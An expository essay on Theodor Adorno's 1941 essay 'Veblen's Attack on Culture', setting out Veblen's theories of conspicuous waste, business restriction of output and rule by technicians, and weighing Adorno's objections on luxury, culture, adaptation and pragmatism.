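# Adorno's "Veblen's Attack on Culture" and his critique of rule by engineers

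## Veblen's case against waste and for the engineers

"Veblen's Attack on Culture" is an essay by the German philosopher Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) about the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). Adorno belonged to the Institute for Social Research, the circle of largely Marxist scholars that became the Frankfurt School. The Institute moved to the United States after Hitler took power.

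The essay came out in English in the last issue of the Institute's journal, *Studies in Philosophy and Social Science*. The issue is dated 1941, but Max Horkheimer, the Institute's director, signed its preface in Los Angeles in March 1942, so it can hardly have reached readers before that spring. The *Preface* (Horkheimer, 1942) describes the Veblen essay and Horkheimer's own essay on reason as "the fruit of a joint effort of their authors". Only Adorno signed the Veblen essay, but by this account he worked it out with Horkheimer. Horkheimer also announced that the journal would continue as a yearbook for the rest of the war, but no further volume appeared. Adorno reprinted the essay in his 1955 collection *Prismen*, which was published in English as *Prisms* in 1967.

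Veblen, an American of Norwegian descent, studied at Yale and Cornell and taught at Chicago, Stanford and Missouri. According to Schlager Group's *Thorstein Veblen*, his temper and hostility to business kept him from academic success.

*Veblen's Attack on Culture* opens on page 389 with the doctrine that made Veblen famous, that people consume largely to keep up their social standing. Adorno writes that the conclusions Veblen drew from it were close to functionalism in matters of taste, and in practical matters close to technocracy, the government of industry or society by technical experts. Adorno admired how Veblen noticed the violence in respectable things, but objected to his treatment of luxury, his faith in adaptation to industry and his trust in engineers. These objections only make sense alongside Veblen's own reasoning, which he set out in two books about twenty years apart.

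### Waste as proof of rank

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen starts from what he calls barbarian culture, the long historical stage of warriors and lords. This culture was most developed in feudal Europe and feudal Japan, where custom kept the upper classes out of productive work and left them government, war, religious observance and sport. Veblen calls the people whose standing rests on this exemption the leisure class.

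Veblen traced the exemption to a change in the life of early human groups. Small, poor, peaceable groups had no such class. One could form once the men lived by war or big-game hunting and food came easily enough to free many of them from steady labour. People then began to rank occupations. Exploit, which meant turning the energies of some other agent (an enemy, a large animal) to one's own ends, brought honour. Industry, the shaping of passive material into something new, fell to women and slaves. In many hunting tribes, Veblen reported, a man was not allowed to carry home the game he had killed and had to send a woman for it. Because trophies proved a man's force, work that yielded none became shameful, and on Veblen's account the shame made it irksome.

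Much of this history is conjecture, as Veblen partly admitted. He drew his evidence for the peaceable first stage mostly from psychology, and he allowed that most of the living groups he cited as "savage" might have fallen back from barbarism. But his later argument depends only on the claim that contempt for useful work is old, began in violence, and survives in modern habits such as the dislike of menial jobs.

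Veblen contrasted this contempt with a trait he thought even older, the instinct of workmanship. He thought people seek "some concrete, objective, impersonal end" in every act, and therefore like effective work and dislike futile effort. But this instinct does not always lead to useful work. Where people constantly compare themselves with one another, the wish to be effective becomes a wish to appear more effective than others, which hunters and warriors do through a show of force. Veblen therefore saw rivalry as a misdirected form of workmanship, which a change of circumstances might turn back toward useful work.

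In a settled society with private property, wealth replaces trophies as the proof of superiority. Veblen names two ways to display it. Conspicuous leisure wastes time, and conspicuous consumption wastes goods through spending meant to show wealth and rank rather than meet a need. The waste is essential because buying only bare necessities doesn't show that the buyer is wealthy. In a village, where everyone knows everyone's affairs, idleness displays wealth about as well as spending does. Spending works better in a city because people pass their days among strangers who can judge them only by what they see.

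One of Veblen's examples was journeymen printers, who spent freely on drinking and on treating each other. They could use their skill in any printing house and their wages covered the move, so they were always among new acquaintances. Veblen attributed their spending to this mobility and an ordinary wish to be well thought of, whereas moralists blamed some defect in printers. He added that no class, not even the poorest, gives up all spending meant to impress others.

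Veblen's best-known example compares two spoons, a handmade silver one costing ten to twenty dollars and a machine-made aluminium one costing ten to twenty cents. The cheap one scoops at least as well. Veblen grants that the silver spoon is beautiful and that its beauty is part of its use, but he points out that silver costs about a hundred times as much as the base metal and is nowhere near a hundred times lovelier in grain or colour. If the silver spoon turned out to be a machine-made imitation, so good that only a trained eye could tell, it would look the same as before. But its value to the owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would drop at once by "some eighty or ninety per cent, or even more". And if a cheap spoon resembles the costly one so closely that only its light weight gives it away, the resemblance adds almost nothing to its price or to the pleasure anyone takes in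 it. Veblen concludes that much of what people feel as a sense of beauty is a sense of costliness "masquerading under the name of beauty".

The percentage is a guess, but the argument hardly depends on it. Veblen keeps the spoon's appearance the same, changes what the owner believes about its cost, and considers what happens to the owner's pleasure. The argument has a gap, because the owner of the imitation also stops believing that a craftsman made it, and someone might care about that for reasons other than price. Veblen wrote that gold and many works of art are beautiful in themselves, and that people would not have fought to own them otherwise. He thought buyers mostly want to do what is usual and avoid remark, rather than to show off, and that the standard of expense extends even to underclothing and kitchen utensils, which few outsiders see.

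Veblen says that he uses the word "waste" for want of a better one and means no reproach by it. He accepts that anything a consumer chooses has utility for that consumer, and he treats that question as settled for economics. He counts an expenditure as waste if, acquired tastes and conventions aside, it fails to serve "human life on the whole", and if the custom behind it comes from comparing people by their wealth. Most articles are partly useful and partly wasteful, in varying proportions, and he found traces of display even in industrial tools. He calls the instinct of workmanship "the court of final appeal" in economic matters, including questions of waste. This is hard to reconcile with his promise of no reproach, because by his own definition the instinct leads people to disapprove of futility.

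### Making money and making goods

Veblen carries the old contrast between exploit and industry into the modern economy, where he divides both institutions and occupations into pecuniary and industrial. Pecuniary occupations involve owning, buying and selling, while industrial occupations involve making things. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, he describes the leisure class's relation to the economy as a pecuniary one "of exploitation, not of serviceability", in which the class's interest is to divert what it can to its own use.

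Veblen cared most about what each kind of work does to the people who do it. Competition for ownership keeps the predatory temperament alive, though in a peaceable age it trains people in fraud more than in seizure. The captain of industry is "an astute man rather than an ingenious one" who leaves the mechanics of production to subordinates. People who work directly with machines and materials spend their days tracing and using mechanical cause and effect, and Veblen expected predatory habits to fade sooner among them. Yet useful work carries less prestige. The lawyer ranks high partly because the trade has no "taint of usefulness", while the shopkeeper who sells ordinary necessities ranks with the factory hand.

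*The Theory of the Leisure Class* qualifies this division. It is "by no means a hard and fast distinction between classes of persons", because nearly everyone in an industrial job also bargains over wages and buys goods. The division is between activities, and most people do some of both. Veblen also remarked in passing that the captain of industry becomes dispensable as business dealings become routine. In 1899 he placed this in the indefinite future, but twenty years later he asked who would take the captain's place.

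### Why business holds back output

*The Engineers and the Price System* (Veblen, 1921) collects papers that Veblen published in the magazine the *Dial* in 1919, just after the First World War. It opens with the word sabotage, which the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union, had recently defined as a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". Veblen started from this milder sense rather than the popular one of violence and explosives, and applied the word to the ordinary conduct of business.

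Veblen argues that financial obligations lead companies to limit output. Investors value a company by how much it can earn, regardless of how much it can produce. They base that value on roughly the highest ordinary rate of earnings the company has reached so far, and its managers must then meet fixed charges on that value or go bankrupt. They therefore cannot let prices fall, so they limit output to "what the traffic will bear", the amount that brings the largest net income. This amount has no tendency to match either what the plant could make or what people need. None of this requires bad intent, and Veblen repeatedly says, in a deadpan tone, that no one is to blame.

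In *The Engineers and the Price System* he sorts the resulting losses under four heads:

- idle resources, equipment and workers, whether managers leave them idle on purpose or through ignorance;
- salesmanship, which takes in surplus shops and merchants, advertising, sales agents, fancy packaging, adulteration and the multiplication of brands;
- the production and selling of superfluities and spurious goods;
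- dislocation, sabotage and duplication, such as needless cross-shipping of freight, the cornering of resources, and the withholding of facilities or information from rivals.

Veblen considered salesmanship perhaps the gravest form of waste. He estimated that, on average, about half of what consumers pay covers the cost of selling and the profit that selling brings, while the rest covers making the article and getting it to the buyer. For many goods, he put the sales cost at ten or twenty times the production cost. He argued that eliminating salesmanship would reduce both the working population's burden and the business community's income by about half. His estimate does not establish the first conclusion, because the half he attributes to salesmanship includes profit. Profit is money that passes from one person to another, so abolishing it would lower the price without saving the same amount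 of labour.

Veblen's larger estimate is that if competent technicians ran all of industry as one system, aiming at the greatest output of goods and services, output "would doubtless exceed the current output by several hundred per cent". He gives no calculation, but two of his other guesses support a similar figure. He says the community lives on appreciably less than half of what its equipment could produce at full capacity, and that something like half of what it does produce goes on wasteful superfluities. If capacity is 100, actual output is under 50 and useful output under 25, so full capacity used entirely for useful goods would produce more than four times the present useful supply. None of these figures comes from a survey, as Veblen in effect conceded when he said that the first task for anyone who wanted to change the system was a proper inquiry into waste.

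Veblen did not think larger combinations of companies would cure the trouble by ending the competition that causes it. Even a single all-embracing trust would still restrict output so that it could buy cheap and sell dear at the expense of everyone outside it. Its managers would also go on competing with their own shareholders. He cited a railway president who testified that his two lines had not made reasonable earnings in about twenty-five years. Over that time, the president's own fortune had grown from twenty dollars to an estimated 150 million or more.

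### The soviet of technicians

Veblen describes modern industry as a single interlocking system in which a failure at one point upsets the rest. In his account, only the technicians understand it well enough to keep it going, and the owners' agents contribute only the power to veto. He argued that if the owners lost control, it would pass to the technicians, since "there is no third party" able to take it. The book's last chapter, a memorandum on a "practicable soviet of technicians", describes how that might happen. The word soviet, Russian for council, had recently become widely known through the revolution of 1917.

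*The Engineers and the Price System* sets out a plan centred on a small executive council in three parts, for resources, transport and the distribution of finished goods. The council would allocate power, equipment and materials among the main industries, which Veblen thought almost nobody did under private ownership. It would also control transport, because allocations take effect only when the goods move. It would consult spokesmen from the branches of industry and work through local councils. It would employ economists too, because Veblen thought engineers knew little about how economic forces work at large. For retail distribution, the planners could learn from the Chicago meat packers, the chain stores and the mail-order houses, which had already cut much of the usual waste for their owners' benefit.

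Veblen would bar people with business training, or with experience in large business undertakings, from every responsible post. He granted that they meant well, but argued that they measure everything in price and profit. Those measures mislead once industry aims at useful output, so that even the ablest businessmen become "well-intentioned deaf-mute blind men". His evidence was the American war administration, which had put businessmen in charge of production and had, he said, mainly safeguarded investments. Output per worker and per machine nevertheless rose appreciably during the war. Veblen attributed the rise to businessmen being too stretched to control their technicians as strictly as usual. He may be right, but he offers this as a presumption, and the urgency of the war could also explain the rise.

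The legal change is to cancel absentee ownership. Veblen counts as an absentee owner anyone who owns an industrially useful thing but does not habitually work with it, or who needs other people's labour to use it. Commercial office work does not count as working with it. A machinist may keep a lathe he runs alone, but becomes an absentee owner if he hires a second man to run it with him. Property that a household uses without hired help is exempt, while all corporate ownership would end. Veblen thought that one act voiding company securities, partnership articles and debts would probably be enough in practice. He called what would disappear "a legal make-believe", since the machines would stay in place and the workers would keep their knowledge. Hardship would come "thick and fast" to people who lived on income from such ownership. He noted this as a pity but did not pursue it, or argue the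 scheme's moral merits, because his subject was whether the scheme could work.

To force the change, enough engineers would strike to bring industry to a stop. Veblen thought a few weeks would suffice, and he used the union's phrase for it, a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". Restarting production under the new system would be harder, because the technicians would need the "aggressive support" of trained workers in transport and the primary industries, and at least the "tolerant consent" of the population. Without these they would achieve only a spell of hardship and quarrelling, and even a brief failure to keep goods flowing would bring the enterprise down. They would therefore first need a campaign of inquiry and publicity, detailed plans of organisation, and a common understanding with the workers. The council would select itself, but it would last only as long as the industrial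 rank and file supported it.

Veblen saw no sign that any of this had begun. He said at the start of the memorandum that it would show there was "no fear, and no hope" of an effective overturn in America, and he thought the owners were more likely to give up a system they could no longer manage than to be thrown out. Americans revered businessmen and regarded technicians as cranks. The technicians largely agreed, and were content with their pay. The workers belonged to rival unions and had little sympathy with the engineers, and the newspapers kept the public uninformed. Readers have disagreed ever since about how seriously he meant the plan, but he made it fairly clear that he did not expect it to happen soon. He wrote more than once that absentee ownership was secure, adding "just yet" each time.

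## Whether luxury and culture are only waste

Adorno accepts much of Veblen's case against luxury before attacking it. He traces the case to a single experience, which he calls "false uniqueness" (p. 392). Factories make identical goods in growing numbers, yet each article is presented to the buyer as special. Veblen could not stand this pretence and wanted things to look as alike as they were. Adorno considers the pretence easy to see in 1941, when advertisers had worn out words like "quaint", but finds it remarkable that Veblen saw it in 1899.

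Adorno's reading fits Veblen's text. Veblen wrote that beauty calls for "expression of the generic", and he complained that the demand for novelty turned objects of taste into collections of oddities. He thought the bare side and back walls of the better city apartment houses, which no artist had touched, were usually their best feature.

### The fortress and the playing field

The passage that most impressed Adorno concerns charity buildings. Donors leave money for a foundling asylum or a home for invalids, and the builders spend an appreciable share on ugly but expensive stone, grotesque details, battlements, turrets and massive gates. Veblen, whom Adorno quotes on page 393, thought the design suggested "certain barbaric methods of warfare". He saw it as waste and a survival of barbarian taste. Adorno also saw a threat in it, and called the asylum a herald of the "torture palaces of the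 National Socialists". His reading depends largely on hindsight. Battlements on an orphanage suggest that its patrons liked the look of old power, but Britain and America built many mock-medieval institutions without becoming fascist.

The two men had more common ground on sport. Veblen classed all of it as exploit, from prize-fights to angling and yachting, and explained its appeal by two conflicting demands. Leisure-class custom rules out useful activity, while the instinct of workmanship makes purposeless exertion tedious. A game satisfies both because it has a goal, but one that is useless to everyone. Veblen noticed that even mild, matter-of-fact men go out shooting with more weapons than they need, to convince themselves that the outing is serious. He also thought that clergymen who sponsored "boys' brigades" were passing the fighting temper on to the young.

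Adorno agreed and went further (pp. 394–395). He called sporting displays models for fascist rallies, since both combine licensed aggression with a love of discipline. Veblen had looked only for the wish to hurt or beat others, and Adorno added a wish to obey and to suffer. He also denied that sport was just a survival from the past. Machines had taken over much of what the body used to do, and sport gives some of it back, but in a way that trains people to serve machines. On this view, the footballer, whom Veblen considered a throwback, is adapting to industry. Adorno cites no study of athletes or workers, and his point fits drilled team games, which somewhat resemble factory work, better than it fits angling.

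Adorno also admired Veblen for taking the position of women seriously. In Veblen's account, the wife began as the man's drudge, producing goods for him to consume, and became "the ceremonial consumer of goods which he produces". A middle-class husband works hard so that his wife can be visibly idle. Veblen wrote that upper-class men admired strong, large-limbed women when they valued women for their labour. Once wives were expected to be idle, these men admired tiny hands and feet and a waist so narrow that it suggested illness, because these showed that a woman could not work and that someone could afford to keep her.

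On page 396, Adorno drew two opposite conclusions from the fact that a lady of the leisure class stayed out of economic competition, and admitted that he was taking some liberty with Veblen's wording. The first was that she was less likely to pick up predatory habits and more likely to desert her class. The second was that dependence damaged her and made her conservative, and that having escaped production, she was caught all the more firmly in consumption. Adorno concluded that emancipation should not aim to make women more like shrewd, efficient men, because society had mutilated those men too.

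Posnock (1987), in *Henry James, Veblen and Adorno*, compares this with two other passages. Veblen calls the corset a mutilation that makes a woman visibly unfit for work, and the novelist Henry James describes the American woman of the 1900s as "a new human convenience". Posnock finds women treated as commodities in all three, but warns that Veblen differs significantly from the other two. His notes link James and Adorno through their dislike of closed systems and their doubts about a fixed, self-identical self.

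### Culture explained by its imitations

Adorno's objection starts from the imitation temples, cathedrals and Italian palaces built in nineteenth-century cities to show off wealth and power. He thought Veblen was right about the imitations but wrong to treat the originals as equally false. Veblen "explains culture through the trash, not vice versa", he wrote on page 394. Culture may have become advertising in one period, but it does not follow that it always was. Adorno argues that Veblen's explanation leaves out the belief that magic rites had real power, sexual motives and their symbols, the compulsion to make art, and the longing to escape usefulness altogether.

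Adorno quotes a preface by the American writer Stuart Chase to show that Veblen's argument covered all of history. Chase said that people above bare subsistence had never used their surplus mainly for useful purposes. Veblen himself was more careful. He thought that feasts probably began in conviviality and religion and became a means of display later, though still very early. He also called the feather mantles of Hawaii "undeniably beautiful" for their colour, composition and skilled work, though he judged them unfit for any other economic purpose. But he treated this beauty as a lucky result, and thought that the effort to show expense just as often drove out beauty and usefulness almost completely.

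Adorno has a better case on religion. Veblen observed that a local church is usually more ornate than its congregation's houses, yet has almost nothing to make worshippers comfortable. He explained this by comparing the worshippers and their priests to a rich man's servants, whose costly and inconvenient dress adds to their master's reputation but not to their own comfort. He granted that splendour lifts worshippers' spirits and that the austerity feels right to them. He mentioned mortification of the flesh in passing, but never considered that a belief in penance might explain the discomfort better than his comparison with servants.

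Veblen and Adorno disagree most clearly over the mock castle. Veblen saw it as a reversion to the warrior's world. On page 401 Adorno cites the German playwright Frank Wedekind's remark that kitsch, or showy and sentimental imitation art, is the Gothic or Baroque of our time. Adorno took this to mean that kitsch has its own historical necessity. Machines make things alike, and the market makes each thing exchangeable for any other, so people feel the loss of whatever is particular and irreplaceable. They try to recover it through turrets and other images of a world before mass production. The attempt fails because the turrets are for sale like everything else. Adorno still took it seriously as a "promesse de bonheur", a promise of happiness that people would rather cling to as a fiction than give up.

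One of Veblen's own examples shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. By the 1890s, well-bred diners found candlelight softer than oil, gas or electric light. Veblen pointed out that nobody would have said so thirty years earlier, when candles were the cheapest light for the home. He inferred that people began to like candles once they no longer looked cheap. Adorno could have answered that people began to like them as an escape from uniform industrial light. Candles stopped looking cheap at the same time as industrial light spread, so the example fits both theories. Veblen's theory is better at explaining why people admire a costly new motor car for its price, while Adorno's suits a cheap plaster castle on a mantelpiece.

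### Progress and reversion

On page 402, Adorno generalises his explanation of the mock castle. He argues that when the same principle both develops a society's productive powers (Marx's term for tools, skills and organised labour) and holds them back, "each progress in technics always means an archaic reversion somewhere else". He does not name the principle, but he seems from the context to mean production for profit under class ownership. Owners bring in machines for profit, and for the same reason they keep the machines from freeing everyone from want and drudgery. These hardships therefore remain, and people look for relief in images of the past.

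Adorno's example is a railway station built to look like a castle. Veblen had noticed that stations and castles belong to different ages. Adorno thought the disguise was accurate, because the new technology still served domination, meaning the power of some people, or of the social order as a whole, over others who cannot refuse it. He added that technology appeared without such a disguise only under fascism.

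Veblen's theory implies that archaic habits should fade as industry spreads. Adorno replied on page 406 that the twentieth century had largely swept away long skirts and corsets "without bringing the barbarism of culture to an end". This is a fair point against anyone who thinks barbarism consists of such fashions. But Adorno uses the words "each" and "always", as if stating a law, and never says which reversion goes with which invention or how soon it should appear. Almost any old-fashioned custom in an industrial country could therefore count as confirmation.

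Horkheimer and Adorno developed the thesis in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, completed in 1944 and published in 1947. The 1941 essay blames class society for the reversion. Posnock, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, explains that the book instead traces it to instrumental reason, the kind of thinking that treats everything as a means of control, so a workers' revolution would not be enough to end it. Habermas objected that if reason is this corrupt, nobody has the means to think out an opposition.

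### The two sides of luxury

Adorno writes on page 402 of the "double character of luxury". One side is the part of a society's output that people waste to preserve outdated power relations. The other is spending that serves people as human beings, to the extent that the demand for usefulness has not taken them over completely. This spending does nothing, even indirectly, to keep them fit for work. Veblen wanted to abolish the first and keep the second. Adorno replied that nobody can separate them under capitalism, because the same society produces both the waste and people's desires.

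Adorno worked this out through a remark by his friend, the critic Walter Benjamin, that for a man in love it matters as much, erotically, that the woman appears in his company as that she gives herself to him. Adorno thought Veblen would have jeered and called this conspicuous consumption. But Adorno argued that the lover loves a particular woman with a place in the world, not a human being in the abstract or just a body, and that part of his happiness is that others see them together. Taking away the social part would not leave him with a purer happiness, because he knows no happiness without it.

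The example has two weaknesses. It is told entirely from the man's side, and the woman appears much as women do in Veblen, as someone whose presence adds to a man's standing. Adorno calls that position humiliating seven pages earlier, but he does not connect the two passages. The example also equates being seen by others with outdoing them. Conspicuous waste, in Veblen's strict sense, requires an "invidious" comparison, one that ranks people by wealth. A man who is proud to walk beside the woman he loves need not be spending anything or ranking anyone.

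Adorno saw some value even in the urge to impress. People who show off need others to share in their pleasure, if only as an audience, and he took this as a sign that nobody can be fully happy unless society as a whole is. He therefore wrote that the invidious side of luxury contains "a disfigured appeal to justice" along with the injustice (p. 404). It is plausible that display needs an audience, but his conclusion about happiness is much weaker, because a person can want their neighbours' admiration without wanting them to be happy, and may enjoy it more if they are not.

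### Judging a single extravagance

Veblen already allowed for Adorno's second kind of luxury. His account of early barbarian society describes the women's consumption as merely "a means to their continued labour" and contrasts it with consumption for a person's own comfort and "fulness of life". This is very close to Adorno's distinction. Adorno acknowledges on page 403 that Veblen meant to keep such enjoyment, but objects to Veblen's belief that he could keep it and remove the rest.

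Veblen did not think a shopper could separate use from display. He wrote that a buyer who refused every wasteful element, like the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who lived on almost nothing, could not satisfy "his most trivial wants in the modern market". He thought even someone who made everything at home would add some needless decoration out of habit. So Veblen and Adorno agree that use and display are mixed together in actual goods, but disagree about whether a critic can tell them apart in thought.

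Veblen's test for waste disregards acquired tastes. Taken literally, it would count string quartets as waste along with silk hats, since people acquire the taste for both, and Adorno would be right that hardly any happiness remains once acquired tastes are excluded. But Veblen also traced waste to customs that come from comparing people's wealth. On this milder reading, string quartets are not waste, at least for listeners who would enjoy them without the prestige, and the test is difficult to apply but not absurd.

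Adorno argued further, in a footnote on page 403, that purging beauty of pomp left Veblen with an empty formal idea of it, based on things like mathematical proportion. To be consistent, he said, Veblen should have called for the abolition of art, as Tolstoy did in old age. The part about proportion is inaccurate. Veblen thought people find a form beautiful when the mind takes it in easily, and he traced this ease to very long habit. He added that useful objects are most beautiful when they plainly show what they are for. But he did place the basic norms of taste in a remote past, probably long before property, and this supports Adorno's complaint that Veblen had cut beauty off from any actual society.

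Throntveit (2008), in *The Will to Behold*, gives a fuller defence. He argues that Veblen was no philistine and believed in an inborn impulse to give experience aesthetic unity, an impulse that advances all knowledge. In Throntveit's account, the impulse is naturally altruistic and the most beautiful objects and actions are those that benefit the community, but institutions can establish standards of beauty that subvert the impulse. Tilman and Griffin, in *A second look at Thorstein Veblen*, examine what Veblen counted as "non-invidiously beautiful", beauty that does not depend on outdoing anyone. These readings are a good answer to the charge that Veblen saw only display in culture. They are a weaker answer to Adorno's objection to usefulness, because benefit to the community is still a kind of use, and Adorno was defending things that people value without asking what they are good for.

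Adorno's theory makes it hard to condemn a particular extravagance. By Veblen's test, the turrets on the foundling asylum were plainly wasteful, because they were built with money meant for the children. Adorno admired this passage, but his own theory can also excuse the turrets as a response to mass-produced sameness and a distorted appeal to justice. He compared Veblen to an efficiency expert whom colleagues in the aesthetics department can overrule, and held that no specialist can decide "the ultimate right or wrong of cultural phenomena", because doing so requires an understanding of society as a whole. In his footnote he added that all concrete beauty contains some injustice, but if everything beautiful shares this fault, the asylum's trustees cannot use it to decide what to leave out.

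Adorno offers a partial measure when he calls enjoyment in a competitive society "privational", meaning that one person's pleasure depends on others going without. By that measure he could condemn the turrets, since the foundlings went without to pay for them. But he would then be separating the two sides of luxury, at least roughly in this one case, much as Veblen did.

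## Whether progress means adapting to industry

Veblen's complaints about waste rest on a theory of how societies change. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, he describes social life as a struggle for existence in which habits survive or die out according to how well they suit their surroundings. He calls widespread habits institutions, and his examples include private property and the rule that a gentleman does no useful work. People form these habits under past conditions, so they never quite fit present ones, and every adjustment changes the conditions again. He writes that the maxim of the leisure class is "Whatever is, is right", while the axiom that follows from natural selection is "Whatever is, is wrong". He uses "right" and "wrong" in a "morally colorless" sense, to mean only that a habit fits or does not.

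Veblen argued that people dislike changing their habits and do it only under pressure, which in an industrial society is mostly economic. The rich escape much of this pressure. He thought this explained their conservatism better than self-interest did, though he granted that they also had an interest in keeping things as they were. The very poor are conservative because getting through the day leaves them no energy to think about "the day after tomorrow". He held the leisure class partly responsible, since it takes away the means that would give them energy to spare.

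Veblen mixed two mechanisms in this theory. People change their habits, and circumstances also favour one inherited "ethnic type" over another. The second idea came from the racial anthropology of his day. He said his argument did not depend on which mechanism was at work, and Adorno does not discuss the racial one.

### What machine work teaches

In *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904), Veblen developed his earlier claim that machine work trains people to think in terms of cause and effect. A factory worker must keep pace with a mechanical process and measure exactly. Rank and custom have no effect on whether a boiler holds its pressure. Veblen thought this work demanded intelligence, though of a narrow kind, and weakened the habit of explaining events by somebody's will or authority. Businessmen and lawyers, by contrast, are trained to reason from property and precedent, and he thought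 they therefore found it hard to question these conventions.

Veblen expected the effects of machine discipline to reach well beyond the factory. He wrote that it "acts to disintegrate the institutional heritage", including the ideas of natural liberty on which business relies. emptywheel's *The Theory of Business Enterprises Part 7*, a blog post on the book, quotes his prediction that culture in the machine age would become "materialistic, unmoral, unpatriotic, undevout".

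Veblen inferred most of this from what the work requires, but a mechanic can be strict about engines and credulous about everything else. Veblen did limit his claim, because he thought inherited habits were too strong for machines to remake anyone completely. He expected the largest effect among engineers and skilled mechanics, who have to understand the process. He thought the work produced "an uncritical acceptance of opaque results" in people who merely tend the machines. He also did not assume that industry would win, and considered it possible that war and dynastic politics would end in "popular squalor", with no peaceful community left to start again.

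### Who makes the conditions

Adorno took adaptation to be Veblen's central idea. He summed up Veblen's view as "Progress is adaptation and nothing else" (p. 392). On this view, people must adapt to industrial technology, and ideas are true to the extent that they help people adapt and survive. Adorno called this pragmatism in a broad sense. He knew the label was open to dispute, since Veblen had criticised the philosopher John Dewey's early pragmatism and had defended "idle curiosity", or inquiry with no practical purpose.

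Adorno compared the people in Veblen's theory to subjects in an experiment run by "some unknown laboratory director" (p. 391). An animal species has to adapt to its climate, but people made factories, wages and property law, and some people gain far more from them than others. If progress means adapting to such conditions, it may mean adapting to oppression. Adorno admitted that Veblen knew society produced most of these conditions, but thought Veblen hardly ever asked whether people had to adapt at all.

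Veblen's text contains a partial reply. Veblen mainly wanted institutions to adapt to a community's knowledge and skill. He considered a way of life well adapted when it gave the group roughly the "highest attainable result" in ease of living. By that measure, the private ownership of industry is itself out of date, and an employer could not use the theory to demand obedience. Adorno partly accepted this in a footnote on page 391, saying that Veblen judged adaptation by the whole social process and its level of technology, not by the interest of any one group.

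But this reply does not cover the machines, and there Adorno's objection holds. Veblen wrote, without complaint, that the machine process "compels the adaptation of the workman to his work" and not the other way round. Owners choose the machines and set their speed, and they could choose differently. Veblen treated technology almost as a fact of nature, although people make it just as they make property law.

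### The peaceful primitive age

If adaptation were the only standard, Veblen would have had to accept much that he disliked. He raised this difficulty himself when he discussed sport. Many people enjoy violent games, and ages of fighting and hunting have bred this taste in them, so it could be called normal and healthy. Veblen answered that the instinct of workmanship is "more fundamental, of more ancient prescription" than the urge to outdo others.

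Adorno admired the question but thought the answer revealed Veblen's positivism (p. 405). A positivist, in Adorno's sense, recognises only facts, and so has no way to say that people could live better than they ever have. He has to present the better life as a fact, so he places it in the past. Adorno thought this was why Veblen needed a peaceful primitive age before war and property. He called it the positivist's *asylum ignorantiae*, or refuge of ignorance. He also found it ironic that Veblen, who condemned every "reversion" to barbarism, placed his own hopes in a reversion to something older still. Veblen described the "New Woman" movement of the 1890s, for example, as an attempt to restore woman's "pre-glacial standing".

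An instinct's age is a poor reason to obey it. Veblen would probably still have disapproved of prize-fights if archaeologists had found that rivalry came first. His psychological evidence for the primitive age was also thin. He argued that peaceable traits are so widespread, and return so readily when pressure lifts, that they must date from a very long early period.

Adorno exaggerated, however, when he wrote of a "golden age". Veblen said that primitive man "was not a great success". He described him as truthful and good-natured but also weak, inefficient and short of initiative, "a clever, good-for-nothing fellow". Nor was Veblen sentimental about the future. He thought modern industry works best with honest, diligent, peaceable people who think in terms of cause and effect, but he saw "little ground of enthusiasm" for life among people who were nothing else. He also said that he was judging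 the sporting temper only by its economic usefulness, and that poets and moralists might value it differently. He could therefore have left out the primitive age and argued only that people who want industry to serve everyone should discourage predatory habits. That argument would have been more consistent, but it gives no reason to want industry to serve everyone, and Adorno thought a critic of society needed one.

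### The next step

Adorno was more respectful of pragmatism than his remarks on the golden age suggest. A pragmatist points out that nobody experiences society as a whole. People can know what is close to them, but distant ideals are blurred, so the sensible question is always what to do next. Adorno wrote that these objections "ought not to be overlooked" (p. 408). He agreed that a good society in the future cannot have a separate truth of its own, because it depends on every step people take to reach it. He called the difference between pragmatism and his own method, dialectics, a "nuance" in how they understand the next step. Veblen understood that step as adaptation, while a dialectical thinker looks for what existing conditions both make possible and prevent.

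Adorno compares the pragmatist to a physician who helps the living without worrying about abolishing death (p. 411). He took this attitude seriously, because people who underestimate the powers they oppose end up with empty phrases and are easily defeated. But the physician's calm involves treating people as cases and accepting the final outcome as fixed. Adorno thought that a philosopher should not do the same with society, because its "stubborn facts" may be "man-made bricks in the wall" that keeps people in (p. 412). The task of philosophy is to recognise such facts as the work of society even when they look like nature.

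The comparison favours the pragmatist more than Adorno allowed. Physicians have made many once-hopeless illnesses curable, largely by taking one next step after another, and few of them needed a theory of how to abolish death. Adorno also never says what step he would have taken in 1941.

### Scarcity and abundance

In his most ingenious argument, Adorno uses Veblen's own standard against him (pp. 412–413). Adaptation makes sense where there is "not enough", because people who lack the means to live must accept existing conditions. Veblen tells people to adapt to modern technology, but that technology can produce plenty, and only the organisation of society prevents it. People who want to make use of what the technology can do must therefore stop obeying the rules of scarcity. Adorno concludes that adapting to what is possible today "no longer means adapting oneself at all".

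Adorno supported this with Veblen's remark about the very poor, which he considered one of the most beautiful passages in the book. He wrote that the pragmatist thinks like people who cannot look past the next day because they do not know what they will live on. This attitude fits a society that still keeps people poor, but it is false once society no longer needs to.

Adorno calls scarcity "clearly obsolescent" but gives no figures for this abundance. Veblen's claim that industry could produce several times as much would support him, but it is only a guess. The two men agreed that technology made plenty possible and that the system of ownership prevented it. Veblen described removing this obstacle as adaptation, a word Adorno rejected because it suggested that people would remain subordinate to production.

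Adorno also charges that Veblen's attack on the sheltered rich practically glorifies the struggle for existence. This is unfair, because on the same page as the remark about the poor, Veblen says that hunger and exhausting work hinder progress "no less effectually" than luxury does. Scarcity is also not the only reason to adapt. A rich society would still have to change its habits in response to an epidemic or a scientific discovery.

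### Marx and the interests of workers

Veblen and Adorno also disagreed about Marx. Adorno relied on a summary of Veblen's view by the economist Wesley C. Mitchell, a former student of Veblen's. According to Mitchell, Veblen thought Marx had borrowed from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham a shallow psychology in which people calculate their interests, and had therefore overlooked how daily work drills different habits of thought into businessmen and wage earners. Veblen also thought Marx had taken from Hegel the idea that history moves towards a goal, whereas Darwinian evolution has none. Mitchell added that social scientists would adopt the Darwinian view because it suited minds formed by twentieth-century work, not because it was nearer the truth.

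Adorno called this the "decisive shortcoming" of Veblen's theory (p. 409). An idea may suit people's working lives because those lives have taught them to submit. This is a good objection to anyone who judges ideas by how well they suit people. But Adorno bases it on Mitchell's paraphrase, and someone can predict that an idea will spread without claiming that its popularity proves it true.

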